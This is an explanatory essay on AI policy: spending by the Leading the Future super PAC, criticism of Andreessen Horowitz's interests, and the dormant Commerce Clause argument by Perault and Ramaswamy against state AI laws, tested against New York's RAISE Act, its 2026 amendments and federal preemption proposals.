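In August 2025, a new super PAC called Leading the Future announced it had $100 million to spend. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, identified Leading the Future's funders as Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*.

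Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, and the committee had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to Ithildin's *Andreessen Horowitz*. That profile is unsigned and wrongly describes the committee as favouring AI regulation, so its figures need checking against campaign finance filings.

Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Piper reported that Bores gained support after Leading the Future attacked him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. He later said the money had helped to raise AI as an issue.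 Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that does not show that the advertising caused his defeat.

The committee was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, while its network reported $34 million in hand. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. The committee did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

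Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they won the races they were always likely to win. In competitive races, most of their money backed candidates who lost.

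The committee's funders on record are the firm, its founders, and other investors and executives. As a super PAC, the committee decides separately how to spend what they give, so Ramaswamy's responsibility for government affairs does not mean he makes the committee's decisions.

### Whose interests the firm represents

Critics argue that the firm wants weak rules because its investments would benefit from them. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. One was a $1 million investment in October 2025 in Doublespeed, which uses racks of phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as the work of ordinary people. Johnston chose notorious cases and acknowledged that they did not represent the whole portfolio. The cases show that stricter rules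 could cost the firm money, but not that it chose its policy positions to protect these companies. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

Masnick doubted that the founders cared mainly about startups. He noted that Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies, and that both founders had complained in 2024 about failing to get a meeting with President Biden. They had also praised Donald Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order on AI. Masnick wrote that the founders stayed silent when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 and had OpenAI limit the release of another. He concluded that they had wanted access and power. Their silence is hard to reconcile with their earlier objections, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a firm may also avoid criticising an administration it hopes to influence.

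*Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners sat on the boards of competing AI companies, which a 1914 antitrust law restricts. The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

The firm responds that startups need someone to represent them. Perault and McCune opened their discussion by asking who was speaking up for startups in Washington, and Andreessen and Horowitz argued that large companies already used their influence there against smaller rivals. The firm's financial interest does not make its argument false, since a new company can rarely afford a lobbying team, whereas an investor in many such companies can pay for one and expect a return.

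The harder problem for the firm is that its remedy, ending government regulation of how developers build AI models, would help both small companies and the largest laboratories, including OpenAI, whose president helped to fund Leading the Future.

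## His argument on state and federal power over AI

American states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, while Congress enacted none. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that the Constitution limits how far states can regulate AI, and that states gain no extra power when Congress does nothing. They wanted Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices. They expected broad state laws to burden Little Tech most.

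Perault (2025) had proposed a similar division seven months earlier in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, which he wrote alone. Ramaswamy's own reasoning is easier to distinguish in *Who Regulates AI*, an Andreessen Horowitz conversation in which he and Perault spoke to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school. Ramaswamy said that who regulates AI matters as much as how, because the choice of regulator shapes the rules.

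Ramaswamy worried most about states regulating AI models themselves. Training a model takes months and costs enormous sums, so a developer cannot train separate versions for 50 states. One state's rule on training would therefore become the rule for the whole country. He doubted that even large companies could meet 50 standards, and was certain that startups could not.

He also pointed to the Articles of Confederation, the looser union that preceded the Constitution, under which states restricted one another's trade and smaller states might have drifted towards Britain's commercial empire. He saw a similar danger in the competition with China, whose companies already produce some of the models developers most like to build on. These are reasons for Congress to set a single standard, but they don't show that a court should strike down a state's law when Congress has chosen not to act.

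Congress had recently made such a choice when the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws from a budget bill, according to a post by Farlow, a law student, titled *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*. The moratorium would have lasted ten years in one version and five in a later one. Perault said in the conversation that the firm had supported it. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, although Congress usually provides them. Ramaswamy said critics had misunderstood the moratorium, which covered only some kinds of state regulation. Even so, it would have left a gap in AI rules in areas the essay asks Congress to govern.

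### Preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution empowers Congress to regulate commerce among the states, and a federal law overrides, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. Rubenstein explains in *Federalism & Algorithms* that only valid and binding federal law can preempt state law, so voluntary guidance cannot, and executive orders generally cannot.

With no federal AI statute to rely on, Perault and Ramaswamy turned to the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts treat Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. It has three strands:

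- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. New Jersey, for example, could not reserve its landfills for its own rubbish.
- A state may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. This is the Pike test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).
- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.

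Few AI bills openly discriminate, as the essay concedes, so its case depends on the second and third strands.

The Pike test requires judges to compare things with no common measure, such as money and safety. Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers Perault questioned in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, suggested that judges look for red flags, such as a severe burden or a far-fetched benefit. Iowa once banned the 65-foot trailers that were standard in neighbouring states. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it disrupted traffic across the Midwest and the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

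### Why AI might differ from pork

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore much of the cost. The Court refused to strike down a law just because it had effects in other states, which weakened the third strand. Six justices wanted to keep the Pike test, so it survived, but the producers had not shown a large enough burden.

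Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine. They also write that four dissenting justices would have invalidated California's law, which overstates the dissent. According to Rubenstein, Chief Justice Roberts found that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. That finding would have let the case continue but would not have invalidated the law.

The essay cites a 2025 federal appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law that controlled the prices of drugs sold outside the state. That ruling is a poor guide to AI safety rules. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on Perault's panel, said the *Ross* majority had suggested that only laws tying one state's prices to another's are automatically invalid for regulating beyond the state's borders.

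Perault and Ramaswamy reply to *Ross* mainly by arguing that pork producers had options that AI developers, especially small ones, lack. A farmer could meet California's standard everywhere, keep a separate line for California or stop selling there, and could pass on at least some of the cost.

They are right that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and adapt, cannot leave a state, because it cannot control where other people use the model. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can often block users by location. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' laws. Kedem accepted that location blocking would work for some products and that open-source developers might have no way to separate their markets.

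Whether developers can split production by state is harder to judge. Ramaswamy's point about training is sound if a state dictates how developers train their models. But the laws he and Perault criticise mostly require testing, documents and disclosures, which a developer can prepare once for several states if the rules are similar. Ramaswamy and Perault object in their essay that nobody could limit such a disclosure to one state, because it concerns the whole model. That makes the burden national, but it is still far smaller than the burden of retraining the model.

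On costs, Perault and Ramaswamy observe that the leading developers offer free versions, which have no price to raise. They admit that judges might treat free access as a business choice, which *Ross* does not protect. Companies that charge can raise prices, but a startup that did so might lose customers to a larger rival.

The lack of choices may matter less in court than the essay assumes. Mezzina said that only four justices in *Ross* had relied on producers' ability to change their methods and five had disagreed. Lower courts may still have to follow the four justices' view. If they don't, challengers to state AI laws would have more room to argue their case than the essay claims.

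### The Washington developer and New York's RAISE Act

Perault and Ramaswamy applied their argument to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. In their hypothetical, a developer in Washington State releases an open model, and someone else deploys it in New York. A plaintiff there argues that the deployment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer can no longer release its model to the public at all.

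The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would not have covered a typical startup. Its duties fell on companies that had trained at least one "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included models distilled from a frontier model (trained on it or its output) if the computing cost more than $5 million, but small developers of these models were still exempt because the company also had to meet the $100 million minimum. The essay's warning that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply with current state proposals was therefore wrong for New York.

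If the Washington company was large enough, the next step in the argument is correct. The Act applied to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and it counted making a model foreseeably available to others as deploying it. A company could therefore come under the Act without an office, a customer or a contract in the state.

However, only New York's attorney general could have sued under the Act, and the case would have depended on whether the developer's own release created the risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by an AI model committing certain crimes without meaningful human involvement. When another person caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable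 and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

Even with these corrections, the example raises a serious constitutional question. Mezzina distinguished California's ban on selling certain pork from a hypothetical law against raising pigs cruelly in another state if the pork later reaches California. He thought *Ross* left the second kind of law open to challenge. A duty on a Washington company to take precautions before releasing a model resembles that second kind, particularly if the company never sought business in New York. A court might avoid the problem by reading the Act to cover only conduct connected with New York, an option Kedem noted for such laws generally.

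### The dispute over safety benefits

The Pike test also requires a judge to consider what a law achieves. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the RAISE Act lacked "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI" and only imposed costly procedures. Yet they had already quoted its duty to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act also banned any release that would create such a risk. They counted this ban as a cost to the Washington developer but not as a benefit of the law.

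They could more easily defend the narrower claim that compulsory paperwork may not make models safer and may draw a small team away from routine safety problems towards remote catastrophes. The essay offers no evidence that this has happened in AI. Its figures concern competition. One study it cites found that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. The RAISE Act's spending threshold would have spared most small developers that kind of cost.

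New York's lawmakers wrote in the findings of a later bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information. They therefore wanted to require disclosures and prompt reports of serious incidents. The essay hardly considers this case for transparency as a benefit in itself.

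### What states may do while Congress waits

Rubenstein, a professor of constitutional law, argues that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law. He adds that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient, and that most AI rules fall within a state's ordinary power to protect its residents' health, safety and well-being. Perault and Ramaswamy could accept the first point, since they claim only that inaction by Congress adds nothing to state power. They disagree with Rubenstein instead about how much power states already had, and *Ross* supports his view.

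Rubenstein also describes Colorado's SB 205, which requires developers and deployers of AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination, differently from Perault and Ramaswamy. They wrote that the law had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in Colorado. According to Rubenstein, it protects Colorado residents and applies to companies doing business in the state, so a developer with no business there would fall outside it.

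Perault and Ramaswamy made the same complaint about AB 1018, a California bill that proposed performance evaluations and independent audits to detect discriminatory effects. Discrimination is one of the harms they want states to police. But both measures place duties on the developer as well as on the employer or landlord who uses the system, so they regulate both development and use, which the essay treats separately.

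According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the feared patchwork of state AI laws had not developed by September 2025. They cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, most of them narrow, such as bans on using AI to make sexual images of children. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on developers. Frazier, who shares Ramaswamy's concerns, told him that the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 bills before state legislatures in 2025 were also narrow and local. Fu and Phillips-Robins still consider model development the strongest case for federal rules, because it is a national market with large economies of scale. Their argument supports the policy Ramaswamy wants from Congress but gives courts little reason to impose it before Congress does.

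### The law after the essay

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, aligned the Act with a California transparency law.

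The new text from the New York State Senate drops both the ban on risky releases and the general duty to implement safeguards. The main duties now apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The maximum penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

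Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, but they do not face these penalties. Since the new definition sets no minimum spending in dollars, a well-funded startup with little revenue could have these lighter duties. The Act does not cover a startup that adapts someone else's model unless the startup itself uses more than 10²⁶ calculations.

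These changes address much of the essay's complaint about small developers. They also remove the worst outcome in the Washington example, because the Act no longer forbids releasing a model judged too dangerous. The Act still applies to models that other people deploy in New York. The state's financial regulator may add reporting requirements, but it may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. New York therefore reduced the conflict with California and prepared for federal rules without a court forcing it to.

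In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed SB 205 until 30 June 2026, and the governor and attorney general pressed for changes. This supports the view that the law was too broad, but it shows that a state can correct its own law.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced an AI Litigation Task Force to do so. The order also encouraged agencies to explore withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Harvard Law Review objects that the order treats any difference between state laws as in itself a constitutional injury, whereas courts require evidence about each law's burdens and benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy had been more careful, accepting that many state AI laws raise no constitutional problem. Through the task force, the Justice Department can make arguments like theirs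 in court, but the order itself cannot displace a state law.

The approach closest to the essay's came from Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Unlike the failed moratorium, it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

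By September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted stricter terms. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This last power would be much like the one over releases that New York had given up. Such a law would fit Ramaswamy's view of who should regulate AI models, but it would restrict developers more than the amended RAISE Act does.
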